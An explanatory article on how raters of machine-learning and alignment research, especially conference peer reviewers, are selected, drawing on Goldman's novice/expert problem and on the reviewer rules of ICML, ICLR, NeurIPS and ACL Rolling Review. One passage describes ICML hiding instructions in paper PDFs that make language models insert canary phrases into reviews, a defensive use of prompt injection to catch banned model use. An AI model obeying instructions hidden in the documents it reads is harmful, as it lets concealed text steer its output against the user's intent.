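# Who counts as a qualified rater of machine-learning and alignment research

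## What is a research rater, and what would make one qualified?

A research rater is a person who scores, ranks or reviews research ideas, plans or papers written by humans or AI systems. Scientists have long done this as peer reviewers for journals and conferences. Now that language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, also write research proposals and papers, AI developers and academic groups recruit raters to judge this work too. Much of the rating concerns machine learning, which builds computer systems that learn from data, and the overlapping field of alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend, and to check that they do.

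A criterion is a rule for deciding who qualifies as a rater. It may require a doctorate, a certain number of published papers, a passing test score, or just a colleague's recommendation. Whether a criterion selects people who judge research well depends on what a rater has to do and what doing it well involves.

### What raters do

The simplest rating is a pairwise choice, in which the rater reads two proposals and picks the better one. Gu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *TIGER*, a system that adapts an AI idea-writer to one researcher's taste, asked judges which of two ideas they preferred, with the origins hidden. Experienced people can disagree even on this task. In *Learning to Predict Future-Aligned Research Proposals with Language Models* (2026), three graduate students who had reviewed for conferences compared AI-written proposals with proposals drawn from published papers, and all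 three agreed on only 5–12% of the pairs. Three people choosing win, tie or loss at random would all agree about 11% of the time.

A numerical score requires more of the rater, who must use the scale consistently across items. Two doctoral students working with Gu and colleagues each scored 2,000 ideas from −2 to 2. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests how well AI models judge proposals in AI safety, the wider field around alignment. For this test, ten researchers scored proposals from 1 to 5, where 1 meant the typical output of a language model and 5 meant a proposal worthy of a full-time safety researcher. Scores convert easily into pairwise choices, but with some noise, since people use scales differently.

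The written review is the fullest form of rating. The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) required its 2026 reviewers to summarise each paper and discuss its strengths and weaknesses. They also scored its soundness, presentation, significance and originality from 1 to 4. Finally, they recommended acceptance or rejection on a six-point scale and rated their confidence from 1 ("an educated guess") to 5.

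Ratings can also become the reward on which developers train an AI system to do research. They first build a reward model, a program that predicts the score a particular rater would give to a new idea. A second model then writes ideas, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring ideas more likely. The rater need not look at anything again, so a consistent mistake in the ratings passes into the reward model and then into the second model's ideas. Gu and colleagues built a separate reward model for each rater. The one built on a doctoral student's ratings put 80% of that student's pairs in the right order, against 46% for one built on the ratings of a small commercial language model, although the two also read different inputs. The choice between the two doctoral students mattered far less, since swapping their reward models lowered accuracy by two to five percentage points.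 Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, tested the effect of a weaker judge by training a model to write plans for alignment experiments, with a stronger AI model standing in for the human expert. Training directly on the expert's scores raised those scores by 18 points. Training on a weaker grader's scores achieved at most 39% of that gain, after which further training made the plans worse by the expert's standard.

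### The abilities behind a rating

ICML tells its reviewers to assess soundness and impact separately, because a rigorous paper may be modest and an exciting one may be wrong. To spot technical errors, a rater must understand methods well enough to tell whether a proof holds or an experiment tests its hypothesis. To judge originality, the rater must know the earlier work well enough not to mistake a repetition for a discovery. Judging importance requires a view of what the field needs. These abilities are largely enough for reviewing finished papers, which already report their results. Someone who rates ideas or plans must also predict whether they will work, and ICML's form has no score for that.

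Researchers often call the less technical of these abilities "research taste". *TastyBench* (Mahajan, Yilin and yix, 2025) divides it into strategic taste, for choosing a problem, and tactical taste, for choosing how to attack it. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) separates taste from the skill of carrying out experiments. The person or model being tested only designs experiments and interprets results, while the same coding agent does the programming for everyone. A rater may therefore build excellent software but lack taste, or the reverse.

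Baig and colleagues had their researchers discuss disagreements in pairs, then used a language model to sort the transcripts by cause. In 23% of cases, the two researchers had different expectations about the facts, such as how well a technique would generalise. In 21%, they weighed importance, tractability and novelty differently. In 17%, one of them had misread the proposal, and in 9%, one did not know of relevant earlier work. A better-prepared rater would avoid the last two problems. The first two are harder to classify, since a difference over importance may come from one rater's better judgement or from different values.

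A judge can be good at assessing a paper's correctness and poor at assessing its originality or significance. *How Well Do LLMs Perform in Peer Review?* (2026) gives a clear example, in which a language model judged finance and accounting papers. For the finance papers, the model's correctness scores had almost no correlation with its scores for originality (0.05) or significance (−0.08). Its correctness scores helped predict which papers journals published, but its originality and significance scores did not. This does not establish that these abilities are as separate in humans, but it is a reason not to treat skill at finding errors as proof of skill at judging importance.

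### How can a non-expert pick an expert?

The people who set criteria often cannot check these abilities themselves. A recruiter at a company that hires raters may know no machine learning, and a conference organiser who knows one branch of the field is a newcomer to most others. Socrates raises the same problem in Plato's *Charmides* when he wonders whether a man can tell a real doctor from a pretender. The philosopher Alvin Goldman gave it its modern form in *Experts* (2001), where two self-declared experts contradict each other and a novice with no usable opinions on the subject must decide which to trust.

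Goldman distinguishes being an expert from having a reputation as one. In the full sense, an expert has many true beliefs about a subject and the skill to apply them to new questions. In a weaker sense, an expert knows the evidence and the literature thoroughly but may be wrong on the main questions. The difference between these two senses also matters for raters, since a person can know all the prior work and still predict badly which ideas will succeed. Goldman then examines five kinds of evidence that a novice can use to judge experts, and each has a counterpart among the criteria now in use for raters.

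Goldman first considers the experts' arguments. A novice can't check most of the premises, but can notice when one expert answers every objection and the other leaves several unanswered. Goldman counts this as a real but inconclusive sign of expertise, because practised debaters can also look well informed. Reviewers' written justifications offer similar evidence today. ICML requires reviewers to explain any score of "fair" or "poor", so the area chair (the senior volunteer who oversees a paper's reviewers) can weigh their reasons. Fluent writing is a weaker sign of expertise now that a language model can draft a review, and ICML assigns each reviewer a policy on using language models.

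The second kind of evidence is agreement from other experts, and here Goldman's analysis is mathematical. Let H be a claim such as "this idea will work". Learning that expert X believes H should multiply the novice's odds on H by the probability that X would believe it if it were true, divided by the probability that X would believe it if it were false. If a second expert, Y, concurs, the odds are to be multiplied again by:

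P(Y believes H, given that X does and H is true) ÷ P(Y believes H, given that X does and H is false)

Suppose X endorses 80% of good ideas and 40% of bad ones. X's endorsement then doubles the odds that an idea is good. If Y is equally accurate and judges independently, Y's endorsement doubles the odds again. If Y copies X, Y endorses everything X endorses, good or bad, so Y's endorsement adds no evidence. The same is true if Y follows X only some of the time, as long as Y is equally likely to follow X's endorsement of a good idea and of a bad one. Y's endorsement is useful only if Y would sometimes reject a bad idea that X endorsed.

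Projects that keep only the raters or ratings that agree with other people's rely on this second kind of evidence. Baig and colleagues chose their filters partly by how much each one increased agreement with other researchers. All ten of their raters came from two organisations, a fellowship and a research centre. The more of their shared opinions they had learned from the same people, the less their agreement would count under Goldman's fraction.

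Appraisals by other experts, including formal credentials, come third. Goldman treats a degree as another form of agreement, because the certifiers pass candidates who have mastered the methods they think basic and who know or accept the propositions they think fundamental. He points to a critique of the mental-health professions, where credentials are common but the expertise behind them is in doubt. Most of the common criteria for research raters belong in this category: the doctorate, years of experience, and ICML's rule that a "qualified" reviewer must be nominated for each submitted paper. Publication records belong here too, although they look like records of success, because acceptance shows that earlier reviewers approved of a paper, not whether its findings held up.

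Interests and biases are the fourth kind, and often the easiest for an outsider to discover. Goldman cites a study of research on cancer drugs in which 38% of the reports with non-profit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those with drug-company sponsors. For the same reason, conferences bar reviewers with conflicts of interest and forbid deals between authors and reviewers. These rules can exclude compromised raters, but they don't establish that the remaining raters are capable. They also don't address biases shared by a whole field, such as a habit of overstating its evidence to attract funding.

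Goldman thinks the fifth kind, the track record, may be the novice's best source. He argues that novices can check some of an expert's past answers because many questions that only an expert can answer today become easy for everyone later. Few people can now calculate whether an eclipse will darken Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but anyone there that day will know. A person who is repeatedly right in advance must have some ability that others lack. Jaffe and Sherburn apply the same principle to research when they score a series of experimental choices by measuring the performance of what those choices produced, without a second expert's opinion. Verified experts can then vouch for their students and colleagues, so a credential is most useful when it can be traced back to a record of success. Research track records can be slow to check, however, because a paper's importance may take years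 to emerge and some alignment research concerns AI systems that nobody has built.

Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, considers such criteria sound but doubts that they can do what Goldman wants, because using them well already takes expertise. Scientists constantly depend on one another for data, methods and theories, and only someone who knows the field can tell healthy reliance from herd behaviour. Citation counts have the same weakness, since they indicate esteem and an outsider cannot easily tell whether a neglected author is wrong or merely out of favour. Levy concludes that the criteria extend existing trust to new people, and help only those whose existing trust is well placed. The objection is weaker for an organisation that recruits raters than for a lone citizen, because the organisation can set tests and wait for results. It still applies wherever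 a few trusted insiders choose the next raters, who may share the insiders' blind spots.

### Proxies, tests and errors

A degree or a published paper is a proxy criterion, because it checks for something associated with good judgement rather than for judgement itself. A screening test, a set of tasks that candidates must pass to be admitted, can measure judgement more directly. MATS, an AI safety fellowship, tested the research taste of about 394 applicants for its summer 2026 cohort by asking them to evaluate a hypothetical research direction. Examiners often mark screening tests with gold items, questions whose right answers they take as known, but in research those answers may themselves be an expert's opinion.

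Every criterion can admit someone who judges badly (a false accept) or turn away someone who judges well (a false reject). A stricter criterion usually reduces false accepts but increases false rejects. For example, if an organiser requires five papers instead of one, fewer poor judges may get in, but more good ones will be kept out.

Counting these errors requires measuring validity, the degree to which ratings track the real quality of the research. Validity is hard to observe, so many studies instead report agreement, the degree to which raters give the same item the same score. For the tasks that are hardest to verify, Baig and colleagues explicitly take human judgement as the ground truth and agreement as their main metric. Low agreement shows that some ratings are wrong, because two raters who disagree about which of two plans is better cannot both be right, but high agreement does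 not guarantee that the ratings are valid.

Suppose three candidates rate a study of a lie detector for language models that reports 98% accuracy. Ana and Ben both give it 5 out of 5. Chloe gives it 1 because she notices, as they do not, that the same questions appear in the training data and the test. When another team repeats the study with fresh questions, the detector does no better than chance. Ana and Ben were wrong even though they agreed. If the organiser had admitted only candidates who matched the majority on this item, Ana and Ben would have been wrongly admitted and Chloe wrongly rejected.

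## Who may review papers at a machine-learning conference?

Machine-learning conferences recruit thousands of reviewers every year and choose them almost entirely by proxies for judgement, such as publications, which an organiser can look up quickly. Testing a candidate's judgement would take much longer, and none of the rules described below includes such a test. ICML's 2026 rule is the easiest to examine because ICML gives a reason for each part.

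### ICML's requirements and the reasons for them

ICML requires reviewers to have research experience equal to that of a second-year graduate student in machine learning or a related field. ICML explains that someone with this experience can evaluate a paper's methods, interpret its findings and compare its contribution with earlier work. Good judging needs roughly these abilities, but the standard is low and loosely defined. Researchers outside universities, for example, must decide for themselves how much experience is equivalent.

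A reviewer must also have been a primary author of at least two peer-reviewed papers in related conferences or journals. ICML's stated reason is that people who have published know how peer review works, at least from the author's side, and know the conventions for writing reviews and corresponding with authors. ICML therefore uses its most easily checked requirement to establish familiarity with procedure, and relies on a year or two of experience to establish the ability to judge research. It set the same two requirements in 2025.

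Area chairs must meet stricter requirements than reviewers. They need substantial reviewing experience and the seniority of at least an assistant professor, or an equivalent position in industry. ICML wants them to be able to supervise and guide several reviewers. They also need expertise or broad knowledge in several major areas of machine learning, so that they can judge the importance of submissions and recommend decisions. There is no minimum number of papers. ICML mentions importance only in its requirements for area chairs, although ordinary reviewers also have to score a paper's significance.

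### Where the ICML rule is flexible

ICML lets candidates decide what "primary author" means because authorship practices differ between areas of machine learning. Theorists often list authors alphabetically, so a name's position may have little to do with who did the work. Candidates could reasonably count a paper if they were third author but designed half the experiments, though they could also count one to which they contributed little.

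ICML names 15 conferences and journals, including some for computer vision and language processing, but says the list is not exhaustive. ICML strongly encourages first-time reviewers to have a mentor, such as an academic adviser or a manager, who is qualified, has reviewed before and has agreed to oversee their work. It does not require this, so someone can write a first review without supervision.

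Prospective ICML reviewers had to register by 29 January 2026, a day after the deadline for full papers. ICML planned to check on 30 January who met its criteria and to remove those who did not. However, it warned that the programme chairs, who run the conference, might broaden the criteria after papers had been submitted, so people who failed the original ones might still have to review. They would find out by 3 February. Authors who had nominated an unqualified colleague in good faith faced no penalty.

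This flexibility means that ICML wrongly rejects fewer capable researchers, such as those whose field publishes in venues it did not list. It also makes "ICML reviewer" a less exact credential than the published rule suggests. An ICML reviewer probably has two relevant papers, but may have counted them generously or entered under broader criteria.

### How other venues decide

The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) and the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS) are two other large conferences that cover machine learning as a whole. The Conference on Computer Vision and Pattern Recognition (CVPR) covers a narrower field, and the AAAI Conference on Artificial Intelligence covers a broader one. *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR) is a journal that reviews papers year-round. All six venues use OpenReview, a website where researchers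 keep profiles listing their publications and employers.

Of the five venues, only ICLR publishes a fixed minimum number of papers that a reviewer must have written. *Self-nomination for reviewing at NeurIPS 2025*, by Pascanu, Chen and colleagues, lists desirable qualifications for volunteers, but the 2026 NeurIPS handbook sets no threshold. CVPR and AAAI promise to check candidates but publish no minimum. TMLR finds reviewers through personal recommendations and volunteering, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions*.

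| Venue and year | Papers required | Degree or seniority | Who checks | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICML 2026 | Two as primary author | Experience of a second-year graduate student | Candidates interpret "primary author"; chairs filter registrations | Chairs may broaden the criteria |
| ICLR 2027, reviewers supplied by authors | One, in any author position, at one of 25 listed venues | None | Organisers, using OpenReview profiles | Teams with no qualified author supply no reviewer; chairs may grant others |
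| NeurIPS 2025 volunteers (Pascanu and colleagues) | No fixed minimum; papers count in a candidate's favour | No fixed minimum; a PhD counts in a candidate's favour | Organisers, using an application form | Candidates with other backgrounds may explain their case |
| NeurIPS 2026 handbook | No published threshold | No published threshold | Reviewers report papers they feel unqualified to judge | None published |
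| CVPR 2026 | No published threshold | No published threshold | Programme chairs | Authors new to computer vision or outside it |
| AAAI-27 | No published threshold | "Research experience", with no minimum | Organisers | Extenuating circumstances |
| TMLR | No published threshold | None for reviewers | The action editor in charge of the paper | Anyone may volunteer for a particular paper |

ICLR's criterion is the simplest to apply, since an organiser only has to find one accepted paper on a person's profile. ICLR can reject a person's submissions if their profile contains false information. For 2026, the paper had to come from ICLR, NeurIPS, ICML or an equivalent journal. The 2027 list adds conferences on language, vision and robotics. A doctoral student whose only publication is a robotics conference paper, on which she was the fourth of six authors, would have failed ICLR's test for 2026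 but passed it for 2027. She would still not qualify at ICML, which requires two papers.

These criteria can also exclude experienced people. ICLR acknowledges that its policy may constrain established interdisciplinary researchers who have published outside its list. People who volunteered to review for ICLR 2026 used a separate nomination form, which asked for their position, their number of papers at the main conferences and their recent reviewing. The programme chairs then had discretion over whom to invite.

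The 2025 NeurIPS list was longer but less strict. It consisted of:

- a PhD in a relevant field;
- two first-author papers at listed venues in the past five years;
- ten citations to first-authored papers;
- two consecutive rounds of reviewing for a listed venue; and
- four peer-reviewed papers of any kind, including workshop papers.

Candidates were supposed to meet several of these conditions, but not all, and those with unusual backgrounds could explain in a text box why they qualified. Only the condition on past reviewing concerns experience of judging papers, and it counts how often a person reviewed without measuring how well they did it. Pascanu and colleagues also warned that NeurIPS might invite only a random subset of eligible volunteers, so candidates who weren't invited were not necessarily unqualified. The list for area chairs included five last-author papers in five years (the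 last place often goes to the head of a research group), ten papers in the candidate's area, and repeated service as a reviewer or area chair. For its 2026 track on position papers, which argue for a view, NeurIPS invited applications from anyone who believed they had the experience to be an area chair.

CVPR and AAAI treat everyone who submits a paper as a potential reviewer, then remove the unqualified. CVPR adds authors to its reviewer pool automatically and checks their qualifications later. AAAI's *Main Technical Track* call requires "all qualified authors" to be available for a light load of reviews but does not define "qualified". An undated AAAI form from 2024 or earlier asked for candidates who had finished or nearly finished a doctorate, with exceptions for people who had published consistently at leading conferences. The AAAI-27 call also announces a special track on alignment,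 which has its own standards for judging papers but no separate qualification for reviewers.

TMLR leaves the decision to an action editor, whose job is much like an area chair's. An existing action editor can vouch for a new reviewer, and any researcher can volunteer to review a particular paper, but the action editor must decide whether the volunteer has the right expertise. TMLR tells editors to check the volunteer's OpenReview profile and to refuse anyone whose profile is incomplete, out of date or based only on an unrecognisable personal email address. The email requirement helps editors establish who the volunteer is, but it gives them little evidence of how well that person judges research.

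This approach can admit a good judge with few papers, and it considers expertise in the submission's subject. However, as Levy's objection implies, the choice is limited by the editor's knowledge and contacts. The editors need academic credentials as professors or experience in a role such as area chair. Reviewers also have less to judge at TMLR than at a conference that ranks papers by importance, because TMLR accepts a paper if convincing evidence supports the claims and at least some of the journal's readers would be interested. Action editors must rate the quality of every review before submitting a decision, which gives TMLR a record of reviewers' performance that a publication list cannot provide.

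### Recruiting reviewers from among the authors

Many reviewers serve not as volunteers but under reciprocal reviewing, which requires people who submit papers to supply reviewers for other papers. ICML requires authors to nominate a qualified reviewer with each submission, and anyone with four or more submissions must serve in some role. At ICLR, each submission needs an author who will review at least three papers, and authors with three or more submissions must review at least six. CVPR and AAAI expect all qualified authors to be available to review. CVPR introduced this duty for 2025 and defended it as fair because authors benefit from other people's reviews. This argument for making authors contribute does not depend on their being good judges.

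Requiring people to review gives organisers more reviewers but less control over their motivation, so organisers add penalties and rewards. ICML may reject all the papers of a reviewer who neglects their reviews, and it gives the top 25% of reviewers free registration. NeurIPS withholds the reviews of authors' own papers until they have finished reviewing other people's. If authors seriously neglect their reviewing, NeurIPS may also desk-reject their papers, which means rejecting them without completing the usual review process. CVPR can also desk-reject the papers of reviewers whose work it considers "highly irresponsible". ACL Rolling Review covers the main conferences on language processing, and its *Changes to reviewer volunteering requirement and incentives in May 2025 cycle* bars highly irresponsible reviewers from submitting in the next round.

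The criterion can also limit submissions. ICLR exempts a paper from the reviewing duty if none of its authors is qualified to review, but from 2027 each author may submit only one such paper. At ICLR 2026, about 20% of submissions had no author among the conference's final reviewers and chairs. Organisers desk-rejected a quarter of these papers and accepted the rest at about half the rate of papers whose authors included a reviewer or chair. Some of the 20% may have had a qualified author who did not serve. The lower acceptance rate is evidence about the papers, but it doesn't show how well their authors would have reviewed other people's work.

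ICLR acknowledges that the limit may tempt qualified researchers to offer their names to papers they didn't contribute to, because a team with no qualified author can escape the limit by adding one. If such a paper is accepted, it counts towards the added researcher's qualifications at the next check. The chairs have asked people to report these arrangements, and they see the separate limit of 20 papers per author partly as a way to contain them.

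Authors who serve as reviewers can also trade favours. Reviewers usually bid on the submissions they would like to review, so two authors, however well qualified, can agree to bid on each other's papers and exchange high scores. AAAI (2026) therefore set its assignment algorithm to prevent two people from reviewing each other's papers if both had bid to do so. The algorithm also penalises such pairs when they arise without bids, as can happen when few people know a narrow subject. Organisers will check the reviews from any remaining pairs for unusual or unsupported scores.

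### Does the qualified person do the judging?

A reviewer can meet a conference's eligibility rules and still be unqualified to review a particular paper. Someone with ten papers on computer vision, for example, may be a beginner in learning theory. Conferences try to prevent such mismatches with reviewers' bids and affinity scores, which estimate how closely a submission matches a reviewer's publications. These methods can fail. Some reviewers who joined ICML's 2026 pool late had to bid on papers far from their own fields because ICML had not yet calculated their scores. NeurIPS asks reviewers to tell the area chair if they feel unqualified for an assigned paper. It also asks them to rate their own confidence, but advises area chairs to rely on the quality of the review instead, since confidence may reflect personality more than knowledge.

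Conferences differ on whether a qualified reviewer may pass the work to someone else. NeurIPS forbids reviewers to submit a review that someone else wrote, even to train a student, because organisers could not check that person for conflicts of interest and that person could not join the discussion of the paper. ACL Rolling Review allows senior researchers to mentor secondary reviewers and rely on them.

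Language models make it much easier for reviewers to delegate their work, and conferences disagree about how much to allow. ICML banned all use of them in reviewing in 2025 because it wanted reviews from researchers who had read, understood and evaluated the papers themselves. CVPR treats a review written with substantial help from a model as irresponsible. ICLR's 2026 policy allowed reviewers to use models if they disclosed it and took responsibility for the result. NeurIPS planned an experiment for 2026 in which each reviewer could use an approved model on some papers but no model on others. AAAI generates a separate AI review with no score and shows it to reviewers only after they have submitted their own, so it cannot influence their first judgement.

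ICML replaced its ban with two policies for 2026. Policy A prohibited reviewers from using language models, while Policy B let them use models to understand a paper and related work and to polish a review. ICML's *LLM Policy* calls this a compromise between reviewers' working habits and the wishes of authors who do not want models to read their papers. ICML assigned Policy A only to reviewers who had chosen it or had said that either policy would suit them.

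ICML then checked whether the Policy A reviewers had kept their word. In *On Violations of LLM Review Policies*, Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2026) reported that 506 of them had used a language model, in 795 reviews altogether. The organisers had built a dictionary of 170,000 phrases and picked two at random for each paper. They then added hidden text to the paper's PDF that instructed language models to include both phrases in any review they wrote. A reviewer who gave the file to a model and copied its answer would probably copy the phrases too. The chance of picking any particular pair was below one in ten billion, so an honest reviewer was very unlikely to write both by accident. Agarwal and colleagues put the chance of one or more false accusations among all the Policy A reviews at 0.0001. A person also inspected every flagged review, in case the reviewer had merely pointed out the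 hidden text.

The organisers deleted all 795 reviews. They removed 51 people from the pool because a model had contributed to more than half of their reviews. If a submission had nominated an offender as its reviewer under the reciprocal rule, ICML rejected that submission as well. It rejected 497 papers this way, about 2% of all submissions, which also penalised the offenders' co-authors. These papers had nominated 398 of the 506 offenders. No active submission had nominated the other 108.

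The true number of violations was probably higher. A reviewer could easily remove the hidden instruction or rewrite the model's text, and the method was publicly known for almost the whole reviewing period. Models also sometimes ignored the instruction, though most followed it in more than 80% of tests. The 795 reviews made up about 1% of all reviews at the conference, but that total includes reviews under Policy B, where ICML took no action, so the share among Policy A reviews must have been larger.

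Nearly four in five of the offenders were nominated reciprocal reviewers, but Agarwal and colleagues do not report how many of the Policy A reviewers were reciprocal reviewers, so the figures do not show whether people who have to review are more likely to delegate than volunteers are. They also did not assess the quality of the flagged reviews or the intentions behind them. Some offenders may have read the paper and reached their own view before asking a model for help. Still, 506 people passed through ICML's recruitment process, promised to work without a model, and then used one. The organisers could not tell from these reviewers' publication records how much of the judgement in the reviews was their own.

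## What happens to the rules when submissions outgrow the reviewers?

Between May 2025 and August 2026, ACL Rolling Review (ARR) loosened its definition of a qualified reviewer three times. Submissions to its May cycle rose from about 8,000 in 2025 to 17,000 in 2026 (Reiter, 2026, *What is the purpose of ACL conferences*). ARR explained most of its decisions publicly, so its case shows how a shortage of reviewers can change who counts as qualified.

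ARR reviews papers for the conferences of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), the main scientific society for language processing. In each cycle, three reviewers assess each paper and an area chair summarises their views in a meta-review. The authors can then submit the paper with its reviews to a participating conference, whose chairs decide whether to accept it. Sound papers that are not accepted to the main programme may appear in Findings, a second tier of publication. Papers published there also count towards a reviewer's qualifications.

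### The three-paper rule and its replacement

Before May 2025, a reviewer for ACL Rolling Review (ARR) needed three papers at the main ACL conferences or in Findings. From April 2024, each team submitting a paper also had to volunteer one of its authors as a reviewer, and some teams had nobody who met the threshold. ARR's *Changes to reviewing workload requirement starting from February cycle* (2025) let these teams nominate an experienced colleague instead. Another problem was that some large laboratories had named the same senior author as the volunteer for all their papers. ARR tried asking such people for four reviews per submission, up to 16 in total, but this became complicated and did not solve the problem.

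In May 2025, ACL Rolling Review (ARR) adopted a rule that any qualified author could be required to review, and it relaxed the threshold for qualifying, which people had said was too strict. A reviewer now needed three papers, two of them from main ACL venues or Findings. The third could be any paper in the ACL Anthology, the field's online archive, or one from a major machine-learning or AI venue, such as ICML or TMLR. Someone with two main-conference papers and one workshop paper in the Anthology would not have qualified in April but would have in May. Unlike ICML, ARR did not ask whether the candidate was a primary author.

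A researcher with ten ICML papers and one ACL paper still didn't qualify. ARR's reason was that each scientific community has its own norms and expectations, and that authors are frustrated when reviewers judge their work by another community's standards. This argument concerns fit more than ability. A machine-learning specialist may see at once that an experiment doesn't support its conclusion, yet undervalue a carefully built collection of texts in a rare language. The rule guards against that mistake, but it also favours people who learned their standards in the same community, and for the reasons Goldman gives, their agreement is weaker evidence. ARR did consider outsiders individually when a paper had no qualified reviewer.

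Area chairs faced a higher threshold. They needed four papers at main ACL events or in Findings, two more at main ACL or major AI venues, and extensive reviewing experience. They also needed either a PhD or a main-conference paper more than five years old. Experienced researchers without a PhD, who are common in industry, could qualify through the last option.

### The surge of 2026

ACL Rolling Review's *An explanatory letter on the ARR May 2026 cycle* (2026) gives the size of ARR's pools. The ratios below use those figures and three reviews per paper.

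| | January 2026 | May 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Submissions | 10,518 | 17,087 | +62% |
| Reviewers | 8,633 | 10,636 | +23% |
| Qualified area chairs | 1,415 | 1,424 | +1% |
| Submissions per reviewer | 1.2 | 1.6 | +32% |
| Reviews owed per reviewer | 3.7 | 4.8 | +32% |
| Submissions per area chair | 7.4 | 12.0 | +61% |

The proceedings of ACL (2026), which drew most of its papers from the January cycle, list slightly different totals of 8,594 reviewers and 1,434 area chairs, but the ratios barely change. Even in January, the conference's chairs helped ARR recruit and still reported delays at several stages.

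ACL Rolling Review (ARR) takes several days to check authors' qualifications, so it learned how short of reviewers it was only after the May deadline. It considered giving all qualified authors the same load, but instead lowered the threshold for reviewers and gave more work to authors with several submissions, acknowledging that the quality of reviewing might suffer. Many authors had asked for a light load and were upset to receive a heavy one. ARR replied that those requests covered only voluntary reviewing, apologised for not making this clear, and let authors avoid the extra work by withdrawing their papers without the usual penalty.

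ARR does not say what the lowered threshold was. It also does not say whether the 10,636 reviewers include people who qualified only because of it, and the published figures fit either case. If the count includes them, the pool had grown by less than 23% under the old rule, and the original shortage was worse than it appears in the table. If the count excludes them, adding them brought the average load below 4.8 reviews.

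The letter mentions no change to the criteria for area chairs, and their number rose by only nine, so they each handled more papers on average. According to ACL Rolling Review's *Peer review process participants*, area chairs usually average seven papers in a busy cycle, with a range of one to twelve. The average in May equalled that previous maximum. Area chairs are supposed to notice poor reviews and ask for better ones, but they had less time to do this for each paper, just when the lower threshold may have brought in less experienced reviewers.

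### Limiting submissions to the reviewers available

In June, ACL Rolling Review (ARR) described the surge as a "luxury problem" of too many good-faith papers. By September it was also reporting spam, and the ACL's leadership had approved a limit on how many papers ARR would review. ARR's *ACL sustainable reviewing policy* (2026), which took effect with the October cycle, guarantees a review only to submissions that name a qualified "service contributor", someone who will work as a reviewer or chair in the same cycle. Other submissions enter a lottery for the remaining capacity, and ARR desk-rejects those that lose. An author may submit at most 20 papers per cycle, including at most five as first or joint first author.

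Each contributor can support two submissions. In return, ACL Rolling Review may ask for up to 10 reviews, or 16 meta-reviews from an area chair. Two submissions need six reviews between them, so a contributor who writes all 10 leaves four for other people's papers. That surplus, along with any work by volunteers, makes the lottery possible. The number of newcomers' papers ARR can review therefore depends on how many people meet its criteria and how much work they agree to do.

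The contributor need not be an author but must know the submission and vouch that it is ready for consideration at a leading conference. ARR can sanction people who repeatedly endorse spam. The same qualification therefore now allows a person both to review strangers' papers and to endorse a particular submission. Endorsement is more exposed to bias, since most contributors will be vouching for their own work.

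ARR tried to offset the new barrier by broadening its reviewer criteria in August 2026. The announcement does not list the new thresholds or compare them with May's emergency threshold. ARR keeps the current criteria on a separate page, where people can ask it to add venues. The *ARR Changelog* records an automatic qualifications checker and another update to the venue list in October. The two-plus-one rule of 2025 is therefore no longer a reliable guide to who qualifies.

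ARR justified the policy largely with one number, which it describes in two ways. In its summary, ARR attributes 38% of the roughly 17,000 May submissions to "authors with no available publication record". In its answers to frequently asked questions, it applies the same figure to submissions that contributed no reviewing. These groups overlap but are not the same, since a team whose only published author has a single paper has a publication record but may still have nobody qualified to review. Some authors with no "available" record may also have had publications that ARR's checks could not find, because co-authors could previously register with just an email address. ARR now requires every author to have a full OpenReview profile with an ORCID, an identifier that separates researchers with similar names.

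ARR's wording leaves unclear which description is right. The figure supports the policy more directly if it refers to reviewing. About 6,500 submissions would then have come from teams that supplied no reviewer, and without those submissions the same 10,636 people would have had about three reviews each to write, fewer than in January. If the figure refers to publication records, it shows how many teams were new or hard to identify, and the share that supplied no reviewer could be higher.

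Someone suggested allowing each newcomer one free submission, much as ICLR does from 2027. ACL Rolling Review rejected the idea because most authors in the 38% were submitting only one paper, and the exemption would have covered most of the papers that caused the overload.

### Qualifying by reviewing well

The September policy also lets people without enough publications apply for manual verification if they have a "stellar record" of reviewing or secondary reviewing for ACL Rolling Review (ARR). A secondary reviewer helps a main reviewer, who remains responsible for the result. ARR introduced the role in April 2024, partly to train newcomers. It has also proposed certifying experienced secondary reviewers as fully qualified and matching newcomers with mentors.

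A reviewing record is still a proxy, but a closer one than a list of papers, because it consists of the same kind of work the candidate will do. Its value depends on how ACL Rolling Review (ARR) recognises a good review. *ARR Area Chair Guidelines* asks chairs to name outstanding reviewers and gives examples of what to look for. Some examples concern judgement, such as finding a hard-to-spot problem in a paper's code or changing one's mind when the authors supply good evidence. Others concern service or manner, such as writing an excellent review at short notice or being kind about a weak submission. A reviewer could be praised for service and manner for years and still misjudge which papers are sound.

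Authors can also report faulty reviews, but they have an incentive to report the negative ones. ARR has tested an automatic aid called REVAS, which checks whether a reviewer's criticisms are specific, verifiable and helpful. In March 2026 it flagged 209 comments in 120 reviews, and the reviews scored better on the tool's own measures after the reviewers edited them. But REVAS receives only the text of the review, not the paper, so it cannot check whether a criticism is correct.

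Secondary reviewing is also hard to assess as a qualification. The review form records the helper's name, but the main reviewer may have corrected a poor draft or spoiled a good one. To assess the helper's judgement, a certifier would need to see the draft or at least hear from the main reviewer. The helper must also find a qualified reviewer willing to share the work, which is easier in a well-connected laboratory than outside one. The mentoring programme could reduce that advantage if it reaches people without such contacts.

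ARR may now temporarily disqualify people whose reviewing it considers highly irresponsible, and their submissions then need another contributor or go into the lottery. A publication count has no equivalent penalty, since bad reviewing doesn't reduce the number of papers a person has published.

### The case for and against lowering the bar

ARR lowered its threshold in May 2026 because it had too many papers for the reviewers who met the old one, so its definition of "qualified" partly depended on how many reviewers it needed. The 2025 change was also meant to add capacity, but it responded to complaints that the rule was too strict as well. The size of ARR's pool is therefore a poor measure of how many people can judge language-processing research well, since the pool would have been smaller if fewer papers had arrived.

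A threshold changed to meet demand may still be better than the one it replaced. ARR justified requiring papers from its own community by pointing to shared norms, but gave no evidence that people with three main-conference papers judge better than people with two. The stricter rule must have turned away some capable people, which does more harm when reviewers are scarce. To keep January's workload in May, ARR would have needed about 14,000 reviewers, roughly 3,400 more than it counted. It had already told area chairs to assign exactly three reviewers per paper because it could not spare a fourth. Without more reviewers or fewer papers, everyone would have had to work faster, and a tired expert may miss errors that a rested beginner would catch.

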